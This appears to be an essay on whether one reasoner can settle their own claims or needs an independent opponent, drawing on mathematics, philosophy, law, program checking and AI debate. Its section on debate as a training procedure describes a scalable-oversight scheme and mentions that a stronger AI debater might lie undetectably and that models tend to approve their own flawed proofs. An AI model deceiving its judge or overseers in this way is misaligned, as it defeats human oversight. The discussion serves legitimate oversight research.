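# Whether a single reasoner can settle their own claims, or debate needs an independent opponent

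## What it means to settle a claim by argument

Settling a claim by argument means deciding whether it holds by weighing the reasons for and against it. One person can state the claim, look for flaws in it and reach a verdict alone. Courts and scientific journals split these tasks among several people, partly because people tend to be lenient with their own case. It has become a practical question in AI research whether this split is necessary or only convenient, because a person may have to accept or reject an answer from a system that knows more than they do. A 2018 proposal is to train a second system to argue against the first and let a person judge between them.

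Mathematics is a useful first case because a sound proof holds no matter who wrote it. Around 1990 Vladimir Voevodsky and Michael Kapranov published what they took to be a proof of an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's connecting two classes of mathematical objects. They had thought of an objection themselves but "convinced each other that it did not apply", as Voevodsky recalled in his lecture slides *Univalent Foundations* (2014). In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a preprint arguing that their main result could not be true. Voevodsky stayed sure that he and Kapranov were right until the autumn of 2013. They were wrong, and the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky now carries a warning that Simpson showed the theorem to be false.

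If someone had asked the two authors, shortly before Simpson's preprint, whether the proof was correct, they could have said that it was, and that they had already looked into an objection and found nothing in it. Their answer would have been evidence about the proof, since two competent people had looked for a flaw and found none, but it would not have added a step to the proof. The strength of such evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one.

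Having more readers does not by itself expose a mistake. In 1992–93 Voevodsky wrote another paper, on which he and two colleagues built their approach to motivic cohomology. Several groups studied it in seminars from 1993 on and used it in their work, but none noticed a mistake in the proof of a key lemma. Voevodsky found it only in 1999–2000, when Pierre Deligne sat in on his lectures, took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be proved as stated, but a weaker one was enough for all the applications. Voevodsky attributed the delay to readers' trust, since they hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct.

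Deligne was not an opponent in any strong sense, and nothing suggests that he wanted the lemma to fail. Simpson came closer to being one. He was right, but Voevodsky took fifteen years to agree, partly, by his own account, because Simpson had a counterexample but could not say where in the paper the mistake lay, so it was unclear which of the two arguments was wrong. Neither case is clear evidence for the value of an opponent. Checking alone is slow too. Nautilus reports that Voevodsky put the ratio at 19 hours of verification for every hour spent on an idea. According to Quanta Magazine (2015), the 1999 error scared him, and he began to worry that he could not fully trust his work until he had formalised it on a computer.

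Language models show the same weakness. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that when a model was asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim the proof was correct even where a separate model trained to grade proofs easily found flaws.

### Who does what in an argument

All of these stories involve four jobs: proposing a claim and giving reasons for it, attacking those reasons, supplying evidence, and giving the verdict. Evidence here means facts from outside the argument, such as a measurement, a document or the output of a program. One reasoner may do all four jobs. A separate judge often knows less than the people arguing; complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem takes, call this judge the verifier.

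*Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a software system that separates some of these jobs. One agent writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Another agent checks the proofs without writing or editing them. It compiles the file, reads the error messages and passes the proof only if it finds no disqualifying error and no placeholder for a missing step. Both agents use the same Lean tool, so the checking agent has no evidence that the writing agent could not have obtained itself. A separate checker can still help, and the designers keep this one because the writing agent sometimes stops early or runs out of steps and hands over an unfinished proof.

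In a self-check, a reasoner reviews its own answer without new information from outside. Researchers who work on language models also call this intrinsic self-correction. In self-argument, the reasoner also makes the case against its own view, as Kapranov and Voevodsky did with the objection they had thought of. In a consultancy, one advocate argues for one answer before a separate judge, who hears no opponent. It is called an open consultancy if the advocate chose the answer rather than having it assigned by an experimenter. In a debate, two parties with opposed goals argue before a judge, who decides between them. In some debates, one party, called the critic, examines a proposed answer and attacks it where it seems wrong.

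Consultancy is useful mostly as a baseline for debate. A judge who does better after a debate than with no help may just have learned facts from the debaters, and a consultancy shows how much of that gain a single advocate would have produced.

### True, justified, established

Calling a claim "settled" can mean that it is true, that the reasoner has good grounds to believe it, or that it is established for other people, who can check it or have reason to trust whoever did. A claim often meets one of these standards but not another. Kapranov and Voevodsky had what looked to them like good grounds for a theorem that was false. Tom Hales had a different problem with the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. His proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems,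 researchers ask*, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* reviewed it for years and could not certify it as a whole. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

The gap has widened now that AI systems write proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have so far learned very little from it. OpenAI also published a version in Lean code. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found, only after two weeks of detailed checking, that the two versions do not match, and that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy. Hansen thinks the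 code does reflect a solution. If he is right, the code establishes the theorem, but the printed argument still needs to be checked separately.

In October OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of physics. This time it did not publish the 1,147-page proof and left its handling to a panel of five physicists. The panel "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before making it public, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The claim may well be true, and OpenAI may have good grounds for it, but it is not established for outsiders, who have only the announcement and not the proof.

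Checking their own argument can give a reasoner better grounds for believing a claim. It gives other people much less reason to believe the claim if they cannot see the check and do not know how often such checks fail. Someone can therefore accept that one reasoner is enough to justify a belief but not to establish a claim for others.

### Debate as a training procedure

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned debate into a way to train AI systems. They started from a limit on human feedback: people can train a system by rating its answers only for as long as they can tell good answers from bad ones. Geoffrey Irving put it in plain terms in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He is bad at gymnastics but can recognise a graceful flip when he sees one. Other answers look good and hide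 a flaw, and he would see the flaw only if somebody pointed it out. The procedure gives a second agent a reason to do so:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won, under an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
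5. The reward is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent maximises its own chance of winning.

The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport needed for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's preference could flip after each of these statements, so the exchange continues, even if the judge feels sure, until one side resigns because it no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind.

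This exchange leaves out almost everything one could say about Alaska and Bali. The full case is a tree of all possible arguments and replies, far too large for anyone to read, and a debate follows one path through it. If both sides play well, each chooses the arguments that are worst for the other, so the outcome of a single path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot rate a move by AlphaZero, a far stronger program, but can watch another copy of AlphaZero play against that move and count the score at the end.

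The opponent in this scheme is also a copy. Training uses self-play, in which one model plays both sides of a game, so both debaters can have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). This is useful because copies are equally strong, and *AI safety via debate* warns that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer without holding a debate. The answer then comes from a single reasoner, though one that learned to answer while a copy of it was rewarded for beating it.

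The scheme depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope for an equilibrium in which both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can and neither gains by changing its strategy alone. Their own evidence came from a toy task in which debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% on random pixels. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from later that year, asked whether the hypothesis extends beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Complexity theory gives an idealised answer, and trials with real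 judges have begun to give a practical one. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes some of these trials.

The proposal also requires that the debaters, however skilled at arguing, be able to reveal something that cannot itself be a lie. For example, two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.

### When the checker shares the mistake

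Copies are equal in strength, but they are also likely to be wrong about the same things. They lack independence of errors, which is the degree to which a checker and the reasoner being checked make mistakes on different questions. Some invented numbers show how much this matters.

Suppose a reasoner answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A checker who catches 80% of the errors finds 16 and leaves 4. Now suppose 12 of the 20 errors come from one mistaken belief that the checker shares. The checker passes all 12 and catches 80% of the other 8, or 6.4 on average, which leaves 13.6. In general, if the checker shares the belief behind a fraction *s* of *E* errors and catches a fraction *c* of the rest, *E*(1 − *c*(1 − *s*)) errors remain.

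Checking more carefully does little to fix this. A checker with the shared belief that catches every error it can see still leaves 12 errors, as many as a careless checker that shares none of the reasoner's mistakes but catches only 40% of them. The reader hears in every case that someone checked the answers. But if no checker ever rejects a correct answer, about 5% of the answers that pass the independent 80% checker are wrong, compared with about 15% of those that pass the checker with the shared belief.

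*QED* (2026) describes a system that generates proofs for open mathematical problems. When a single session of a language model both wrote and verified a proof, it was predisposed to accept its own argument, including the errors. After verification moved to a separate call to the same model, the verifier no longer saw the prover's working but still often missed subtle flaws. This evidence comes from experience building the system and is weaker than a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that a separate call removes the shared context without removing the habits the prover and verifier share.

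An opponent's contrary interest should raise *c* in the formula, because someone who gains from finding errors will look harder for them. Whether it also lowers *s* is much less clear. A motivated opponent might question a belief that both sides hold, or might never think to do so.

### Three views

One view is that a claim needs an opponent who is independent or stands to gain if the claim fails, because reasoners do not check their own work hard enough. Another is that a single reasoner can be enough, given time, method and a willingness to argue against themselves, since the author of a proof could have found any flaw that an opponent finds. A third is that opposition matters less than independent evidence, and that an opponent who knows nothing new and makes the same mistakes will add little. The disagreement is partly about why self-checks fail, since an opponent's motive can make up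 for a lack of effort but may not correct a shared false belief. It is also about whether the aim is to justify a belief or to establish it for others. Voevodsky's own remedy does not settle the disagreement. He began using a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, and said in a 2014 talk that he no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes or about how to convince others. Defenders of the lone reasoner can say that he needed no adversary, while their critics can answer that the result came from a program rather than from him, and that his reputation had no influence on it.

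## The view that a claim needs an independent opponent

Philosophers and lawyers argued for an outside opponent long before anyone proposed to train one, but their arguments support different requirements. Some justify requiring only another person, who may be friendly and have nothing to gain. Others justify requiring someone who benefits if the claim fails. Still others justify requiring only another standpoint, which the original reasoner might take up alone with enough effort. The difference matters to anyone designing a check, because it is much harder to supply a rival than to build a habit of considering other standpoints.

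### Confidence that has met objections

The classic statement is chapter 2 of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). The chapter is about censorship, and Mill wants to show that neither a government nor public opinion has the right to silence a view, even if only one person holds it. But his case depends on an account of when people are entitled to be confident, and that account applies to someone alone in a study as much as to a parliament. It runs roughly as follows:

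1. Anyone can be wrong, including about the opinions they feel surest of.
2. People can correct their errors, but only through experience and discussion. Experience alone is not enough, because few facts make their meaning plain without somebody to interpret them.
3. Discussion corrects an error only if the objections reach the person who holds it.
4. So people may rely on an opinion only if they have left it open to objection and the objections have failed.

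Mill's view is stronger than advice to keep an open mind. He distinguishes treating an opinion as true because nobody has refuted it despite every opportunity from treating it as true in order to stop anyone from trying. He thinks that only an opinion open to refutation gives rational grounds for action. Even Newton's physics would deserve less assurance if nobody were free to question it. The only safeguard for our best-supported beliefs, he says, is "a standing invitation" to anyone who thinks they can refute them.

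If nobody takes up an invitation to refute a claim, that is only weak evidence that the claim is true. Voevodsky's faulty lemma, for example, survived in open use for years. Mill allows for this when he says that an unanswered challenge leaves us "far enough from certainty still".

He also saw that agreement from many people can be a poor check on a claim, because they may all share the same mistakes. People who distrust their own judgment tend to trust "the world", by which they mean their party, sect, church or class. Mill points out that the causes that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

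Mill also argues that, even if an opinion is true, "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that". He estimates that on morals, religion and politics, three-quarters of the case for any disputed view consists in explaining away what seems to favour its rivals. Someone who has never heard the rival case therefore lacks most of their own, and has no good ground for preferring either side. Mill adds that the objections must come from people who believe them and will defend them as strongly as they can, rather than from one's own teachers, who present them together with the refutations.

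The opponent's sincerity probably matters because a teacher who thinks a position is false may stop at a version that is easy to refute, while a believer will keep looking for a better one. But sincerity is different from a contrary interest, and Mill does not insist even on sincerity. He praises Cicero for studying his adversary's case at least as hard as his own. If an important truth has no opponents, he says, we must imagine them and supply them with the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. He counts an opinion as knowledge if its holder has "gone through of himself" the mental process that a live controversy would have required. A real opponent saves us from doing this work "with much greater labour for ourselves".

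So Mill accepts in principle that a single reasoner can settle their own claims. His argument requires the opposing standpoint, which a real opponent provides more easily and reliably. In the debate scheme of Irving and colleagues, an opponent attacks an answer because training rewards it for winning, so it is closer to a devil's advocate than to a sincere dissenter. By Mill's standard, such an opponent is second best but much better than nothing.

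Opposition also has to extend to an argument's premises. In medieval universities, students had to state the opposing view and refute it, and Mill thought modern education had nothing as good. But he thought these disputations had an "incurable defect" because both sides took their premises from authority and so had no reason to question them.

The chapter gives a better reason for wanting separate people. Mill thinks that in most disputes each side holds part of the truth. He considered the eighteenth-century admirers of civilisation nearer to the truth than Rousseau, yet Rousseau supplied what they had left out. One impartial mind could in theory combine the parts, but Mill thinks very few minds are broad enough to do this, so the parts have to be combined through a "struggle between combatants fighting under hostile banners". This is an empirical claim about human minds, and he supports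 it with episodes from history rather than with any systematic comparison. If he is right, zero-sum debate has a problem too, because a judge who has to name one winner cannot record that the loser was partly right.

### Crusoe's observatory and the morning paper

The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1945) argues in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that reason itself involves other people. He writes that rationalism goes together with the idea that "the other fellow has a right to be heard", and that we owe an answer to people our actions affect. This claim is mainly ethical, but in chapter 23 he also makes one about knowledge.

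Popper imagines a Robinson Crusoe with unlimited time who builds laboratories and an observatory on his island. Crusoe writes many papers, all based on observation and experiment, and his results happen to agree with those of scientists elsewhere. Popper denies that this is science. He argues that scientific method includes correction by other people, and that Crusoe has nobody to check his results or correct the prejudices that come from his particular history. Crusoe also lacks the discipline of explaining his work clearly to someone who has not done it. Popper concludes that part of scientific method is missing and that Crusoe's results are right almost by accident.

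"Close to an accident" seems too strong, since Crusoe can find errors by running experiments. But Popper has a good example of an error that one observer would not easily find this way. Astronomers who time a star as it crosses a wire in the telescope each react with a characteristic delay, known as the personal equation. They discovered it because different observers got different results.

Some invented numbers show why repetition is no substitute. Suppose Crusoe always records the star 0.5 seconds late, with random scatter of standard deviation *σ* on top. If he averages *n* independent observations, the expected squared error of his average is

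0.5² + *σ*²/*n*.

More observations reduce the scatter but not the 0.25 that comes from Crusoe's delay, so he becomes more certain of a wrong time. If Friday also observes, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, their averages over many observations will differ by about 0.3 seconds. They then learn that at least one of them is off, though not which one. If Friday's delay were also 0.5 seconds, comparing their averages would not reveal the error.

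Friday could reveal the discrepancy without wanting to prove Crusoe wrong, and so could a device that recorded the star's passage automatically. Popper concedes that Crusoe might notice changes in his own reaction time and allow for them. So the example supports using a check that is prone to different errors from the original work, but gives no particular support for using an adversary. The need to explain oneself to a newcomer is better evidence that another person is needed, though that person has to be unfamiliar with the work rather than hostile to it. Part of the disagreement is over the word "science". If science means publicly tested knowledge, Crusoe lacks it by definition, but he may still have excellent grounds for many of his beliefs.

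Ludwig Wittgenstein argues even more clearly that a check must not depend on the thing it checks in remark 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He describes a man who is unsure whether he has remembered a train's departure time, so he recalls how the timetable page looked. Wittgenstein says that justification means "appealing to an independent authority". If the man cannot test his mental image for correctness, the image cannot confirm his memory. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

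The extra newspapers are the case where *s* is 1 in the formula for errors that remain after a check, *E*(1 − *c*(1 − *s*)). All *E* errors in the story remain, however carefully the man compares his copies, though he might find a smudged digit in one of them. Similarly, rereading one's own work can catch slips that happen once, but it is poor at catching a mistake that every reading repeats.

The passage supports no more than this, because Wittgenstein is discussing whether a language could be private. A few remarks earlier, he imagines a diarist who writes "S" whenever a certain sensation returns, with only the diarist's own impression to determine whether it is the same sensation. Whatever seems correct to the diarist will then be correct, and so, Wittgenstein says, "here we can't talk about 'correct'". He is asking whether a standard exists at all, not how reliably one person can apply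 an existing one. A mathematician working alone uses words and rules that other people could apply, so the mathematician can be right or wrong even if nobody ever checks the work.

Wittgenstein's independent authority is not an opponent either. A printed timetable will do, and the man can walk to the station and read it by himself. In a nearby remark that bears more closely on self-argument, Wittgenstein observes that my right hand can put money into my left, and can even write a deed of gift while the left writes a receipt, but the practical consequences are not those of a gift. One could say something similar about a person who argues both sides of a question and lets their own side win. The test of a real argument is whether the other outcome would have changed what they believed.

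### Reasoning as a way to persuade

Mill and Popper describe what a lone thinker lacks without explaining why human minds should work this way. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed an explanation in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) and developed it in their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They call it the argumentative theory of reasoning. Its main steps are these:

1. People learn much of what they know from others, who may be mistaken or dishonest, so they have to be careful about what they accept.
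2. This caution would block a lot of true information. Reasons help to get it through, because a speaker can offer an argument and a listener who does not trust the speaker can still assess it.
3. Reasoning evolved mainly for these two jobs, producing arguments to persuade others and evaluating the arguments that others produce.
4. A persuader needs reasons for one side only. A listener needs to reject bad arguments and still accept good ones.
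5. People should therefore be biased and lazy when they produce arguments and demanding when they evaluate someone else's.

"Lazy" here means giving an obvious reason and relying on other people to raise objections. Suppose Ana wants a colleague to take the early train with her and says that it is less crowded. She could first try to work out every objection he might have, but it takes less effort to give this reason and wait. If he has a dentist's appointment that morning, he will tell her, and she can then look for a better argument or drop the idea. Her weak first attempt does little harm because he is there to test it. If she reasons the same way alone, nobody challenges the weak reason.

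The theory predicts that how well someone reasons alone depends on the opinion they start with. Someone who already has a firm opinion will mostly find support for it, so thinking longer should raise their confidence without making them more accurate. Someone with no clear opinion, or with conflicting intuitions, should do better, since there is less for the bias to favour. A group whose members all agree should behave much like one person, piling up arguments for the same side and perhaps moving to a more extreme view. The best results should come from people who disagree and want to find the right answer, because each finds arguments the others would have missed and judges the others' arguments strictly.

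Experiments on how people treat their own arguments directly test the proposed asymmetry, that people are much stricter with arguments they take to be someone else's. The evolutionary explanation for it is harder to test, and one can object that reasoning also helps a person plan or solve problems alone. But the case for an opponent depends only on whether the asymmetry exists, not on how it arose. The evolutionary explanation does matter for judging how far the result extends. Language models did not evolve among speakers who might deceive them, so if they approve their own faulty proofs, the cause must be something else, perhaps their training or the human text they learn from.

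Mercier and Sperber's theory requires a listener who does not already accept the conclusion. It gives less support to requiring one who gains by rejecting it, because such a listener has a motive to reject good arguments along with bad ones. The theory predicts that discussion works best among people with a common interest in the truth. AI debate is meant to avoid a biased verdict by leaving the decision to a separate judge, but the judge then has to detect misleading arguments from two debaters who are both trying to win.

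It is less clear whether the listener has to be another person. If people scrutinize an argument closely whenever it seems to come from someone else, an author who rereads a draft after six months might get part of the benefit. Mercier and Sperber also allow that people can learn to anticipate objections, but they say this skill takes practice, usually in arguing with others, and that resolving to be fair is not enough.

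### Parties, judges and early conclusions

Lawyers have a maxim, *nemo iudex in causa sua*, that no one may be a judge in their own cause. Edward Coke famously applied it in *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610). The College of Physicians in London had fined and imprisoned Thomas Bonham for practising without its licence, and it was entitled to half of such fines. Coke held that the College's officers could not be both judges and parties.

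The argument has three premises: a person with a stake in the outcome is likely to favour the result that suits them, they may do so without noticing, and other people cannot tell whether they did. It follows that somebody without a stake should give the verdict.

The English case *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852) shows how strong the last premise can be. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had ruled in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. The House of Lords set his decree aside, even though Lord Campbell said that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced Cottenham in the slightest. Cottenham may well have had good legal grounds, but his ruling could not settle the matter for the losing side, who had no way to check what had influenced him.

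The legal maxim that no one should judge their own case also bears on someone who proposes a theory and then passes judgment on it. They may have no financial stake in the theory, but they have spent years on it and their reputation depends on it. The maxim is a good reason not to let them have the last word, but it doesn't show that they need an opponent, because a neutral referee who reads the theory alone would satisfy it. Lawyers rely on a separate principle to justify hearing an opponent, *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). Anyone who appeals to the courts in support of debate therefore needs both principles.

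The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a neutral judge is not enough, in a 1958 report on the duties of lawyers, written with John Randall, and again in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). He described an official who has to investigate and decide a dispute without advocates. The official needs a provisional theory of the case from the start to tell which testimony is relevant. Quite early, "a familiar pattern will seem to emerge from the evidence", and the official gives the case the label that goes with the pattern. From then on, evidence that fits the label makes a strong impression on the official, who gives only divided attention to evidence that conflicts with it, and the provisional theory becomes the conclusion.

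Fuller argues that even a conscientious official with nothing at stake will do this, because the inquiry depends on the same theory that causes the problem. His argument is harder to escape than the maxim because it doesn't rely on laziness or prejudice. He thought that only opposing advocates could reliably prevent the problem, by keeping two readings of the case open until both had been properly heard.

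A small bias at each step can have a large effect. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds between a familiar explanation and an unfamiliar one, and the first clue makes the familiar one three times as likely as the other. Twelve more clues follow, all independent. Five should each double the odds of the familiar explanation, and seven should each halve them. The correct final odds are 3 × 2⁵ ÷ 2⁷, or 3 to 4, so the unfamiliar explanation is slightly more likely. But if the investigator gives the seven contrary clues half their proper weight, each divides the odds by √2 instead of 2. The final odds are then about 8.5 to 1 for the familiar explanation, so the investigator is roughly 89% confident in the less likely answer despite having looked at all thirteen clues.

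Fuller's advocates must take opposing sides, but unlike Mill, he does not require them to believe what they argue. Lawyers argue for the client who hired them out of professional duty and for pay, whether or not they are convinced. It is less clear that Fuller's argument requires two people. He thought one person could hardly argue each side with full energy and then step back to judge between them. But an investigator could write down both explanations at the start and score every new clue against each. That would address part of the problem Fuller describes, at least when someone has thought of the unfamiliar explanation. Settling the question takes experiments, and researchers have since compared trial procedures with and without opposed advocates.

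### Theorems proved alone

Mathematics seems to be a counterexample to this view, because solitary thinkers have established theorems. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, before he announced a proof in 1993. The usual reply is that mathematicians accepted his proof only after others had checked it. Questions from one referee, Nicholas Katz, exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to get round it.

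The reply is right that a proof needs readers to be accepted. It does not show that a proof needs them to be valid, since the repaired argument was as sound before the referees finished checking it as it was afterward. It also does not support the demand for a contrary interest, because Katz, a Princeton colleague in whom Wiles had confided before the announcement, had no reason to want the proof to fail.

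Mill would not have needed the reply, because he exempts mathematics from his argument. All the reasons there are on one side, he says, and "there are no objections, and no answers to objections". That is true of a theorem with a correct proof, but not of the claim to have found one, which is all that an author or a reader has to begin with. Simpson, for example, made a strong case against the theorem that Kapranov and Voevodsky published. Mill therefore concedes too much to the lone mathematician. Wiles was fully competent to ask himself the questions that Katz asked, but he had believed the proof was complete when he announced it.

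## The view that one reasoner can be enough

Those who think one reasoner can be enough argue that an objection is as strong as its content, whoever raises it. If a reasoner raises and answers every relevant objection, an opponent has nothing to add. It is hard to make sure that no objection is missing, and good intentions do little to ensure it. The best methods for checking come from logic and computer science, but the idea behind them is much older.

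### Thinking as a conversation with oneself

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue about what knowledge is, Socrates describes thinking as a conversation the soul has with itself (189e–190a). The soul asks itself questions and answers them, affirming some things and denying others. When it stops wavering and affirms one thing, it has made a judgment, which Socrates describes as a statement made silently to oneself.

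On this view, a person thinking alone already does two of the jobs in an argument, proposing and questioning. Plato gives a comic example in *Hippias Major*, though some scholars doubt he wrote it. Socrates keeps passing on the objections of a rude acquaintance who will not accept a bad definition of beauty. At the end he says that this man is a close relative who lives in the same house, and readers usually take him to mean himself.

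Socrates describes this inner conversation while trying to explain how anyone can believe something false. He warns that he is speaking without knowledge, and he does not claim that the conversation leads to the truth. Nobody, he points out, has ever told himself that odd numbers are even or that an ox must be a horse, and he gets stuck explaining how someone who has both things in mind can mistake one for the other. The same puzzle matters for arguing with oneself, because an inner questioner can easily reject an open contradiction, but a false belief rarely looks like one to the person who holds it. Theaetetus, a gifted young mathematician, proposes that knowledge is perception and sees the trouble with this only when Socrates questions him. Plato's account makes it plausible that one mind can hold both sides of an argument, but leaves open whether that mind will ask the right questions.

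### The opponent inside the proof

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes offers a way to settle in advance which questions a reasoner must answer, at least in mathematics and logic. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), she traces deductive proof to the debating practices of ancient Greece and models it as a dialogue between two characters, Prover and Skeptic. Prover wants to show that a conclusion follows from some premises. Skeptic grants the premises for the sake of argument and then examines each step. Skeptic may ask why a step follows or present a counterexample, which is a situation where everything granted so far is true and the new statement is false. The two compete over each step but cooperate to produce a proof that deserves to persuade.

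This model explains some odd features of deduction. In everyday reasoning, people accept conclusions that are probably true, but a deductive step has to hold in every possible case because Skeptic may bring up any of them. Proofs proceed in small steps because Skeptic has to be able to follow each one. Mathematicians also reason from premises they don't believe, since Skeptic grants them only for the sake of argument.

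Dutilh Novaes argues that Skeptic became part of the method over time. For example, suppose Prover knows that *ab* = *ac* and concludes that *b* = *c*. Skeptic replies with the counterexample *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2. Today's rule lets students cancel *a* only if *a* is not zero, so anyone who follows it avoids the counterexample without needing an opponent to point it out. If every step of a proof follows a rule that has no counterexamples, no opponent can refute the inference.

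A reasoner who follows rules like this doesn't need an opponent to demand a reason for each step or look for counterexamples to it. But the rules don't test the premises, which Skeptic grants at the start. A reasoner can follow them without noticing that a definition has missed the concept people cared about, or that an experiment contradicts an assumption. Outside mathematics, an opponent is mostly needed to find problems like these, because people who disagree about a policy or a diagnosis usually disagree about the premises. Mill complained that both sides in medieval disputations took their premises from authority, and his complaint applies to the built-in Skeptic as well.

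Having rules also doesn't guarantee that people follow them. A published proof leaves out most of its steps, and readers trust that the author could supply them on request. Voevodsky's faulty lemma survived for years in this form, although mathematicians had all the rules they needed to expose it. The built-in opponent can protect a lone author only if the author has a way to apply the rules that is less prone to error than writing the proof was.

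### Checks that are easier than the work

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Discovering that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes a while, but one multiplication confirms it. In other cases the only obvious check is to do all the work again, and a reasoner who does that may well repeat the mistake. Multiplying two square matrices (grids of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns) looks like such a case. The school method needs about *n*³ multiplications, and the answer comes with no explanation that a reader could inspect.

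In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper check. Suppose someone claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*. The test goes as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin *n* times and write the results as a column *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result. This gives *A*(*Br*).
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two columns differ. Otherwise *C* passes this trial.

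The test multiplies only matrices by vectors, so it needs about 3*n*² multiplications. A correct *C* always passes because *A*(*Br*) equals (*AB*)*r*.

If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has at least one nonzero entry *d*, in some row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of the column *Dr* is then *d* times *r*ⱼ, plus a sum that does not involve *r*ⱼ. Once every coin except coin *j* has landed, that sum is fixed, and coin *j* determines whether *d* is added to it. The two possible totals differ, so at most one of them is zero. The test therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2.

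For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but *C* has 51 instead of 50. If the coins give *r* = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and miss the error. If they give (0, 1), the first calculation gives (22, 50) and the second gives (22, 51), so *C* fails. Two of the four possible columns expose the error.

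Each trial uses new coin flips, so a wrong product passes 20 trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the school method. The chance that a product is wrong after passing also depends on how often the author makes mistakes.

This guarantee holds for every wrong *C*, even one designed to pass, provided that nobody chooses *C* after seeing the coin flips. The author can therefore run the test on their own answer without being eager to find a mistake. A hostile questioner is useful partly because the author cannot prepare for the questions, and the author cannot prepare for the coin flips either. An author who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 may still miss an error by repeating it in the check, and the test does not show whether *A* and *B* were the right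 matrices to multiply.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned the idea into a general theory in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker is a short program that receives an input and another program's answer to it, and may also run that program on further inputs. It must almost always accept if the program is correct on all inputs, and almost always reject if the program's answer to this particular input is wrong. It therefore checks one answer at a time and doesn't have to establish that the whole program is free of bugs. Blum and Kannan also want the checker to do much less computation of its own than the program does. This rules out a checker that merely solves the problem again, and in effect builds some independence of errors into the definition by making it less likely that both contain the same bug.

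Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld then showed how a program's answers can be checked against each other. For example, a program might be meant to multiply a number by 7 and give the remainder after division by 101. One can check its answer for *x* by picking a random number *r*, asking the program about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracting the second answer from the first. The difference, modulo 101, should equal the program's answer for *x*. If the program is right on most inputs but wrong on *x*, this check will nearly always reveal the error. But a program that always multiplies by 8 passes every time, because its answers are consistent with one another. Detecting that error requires an outside fact, such as that the answer for 1 must be 7. Interactive proofs, in which a weak judge questions a powerful prover, use random questions in a similar way.

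### Proofs that a program accepts

Most theorems have no shortcut like Freivalds' test. But if an author writes out a proof in complete detail, a person or a computer can check it line by line. In Lean, the author may use any tool to find the proof, including an AI system that often makes mistakes. The finished proof then goes to what Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, calls "a small trusted kernel", a program that checks each step against a fixed set of rules. A bug in the search tools cannot make the kernel accept an invalid step, but a bug in the kernel could, so it helps that the kernel is small and that people have written separate programs to check the same proofs.

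Lean's kernel checks that every step of a proof follows the rules, which is what Skeptic would question, so an opponent has no unchecked step left to challenge. Other people can run the same check without trusting the author, so it can establish a theorem for them as well as justify the author's own belief in it. *Designability of RNA Targets with Up to Two Length-2 Helices* (2026), a paper whose sole author used AI at every stage of the work, relies on this check for a theorem about the design of RNA molecules. The paper ranks the check above its other evidence, including an automated comparison meant to catch the case where Lean had proved a slightly different theorem from the intended one.

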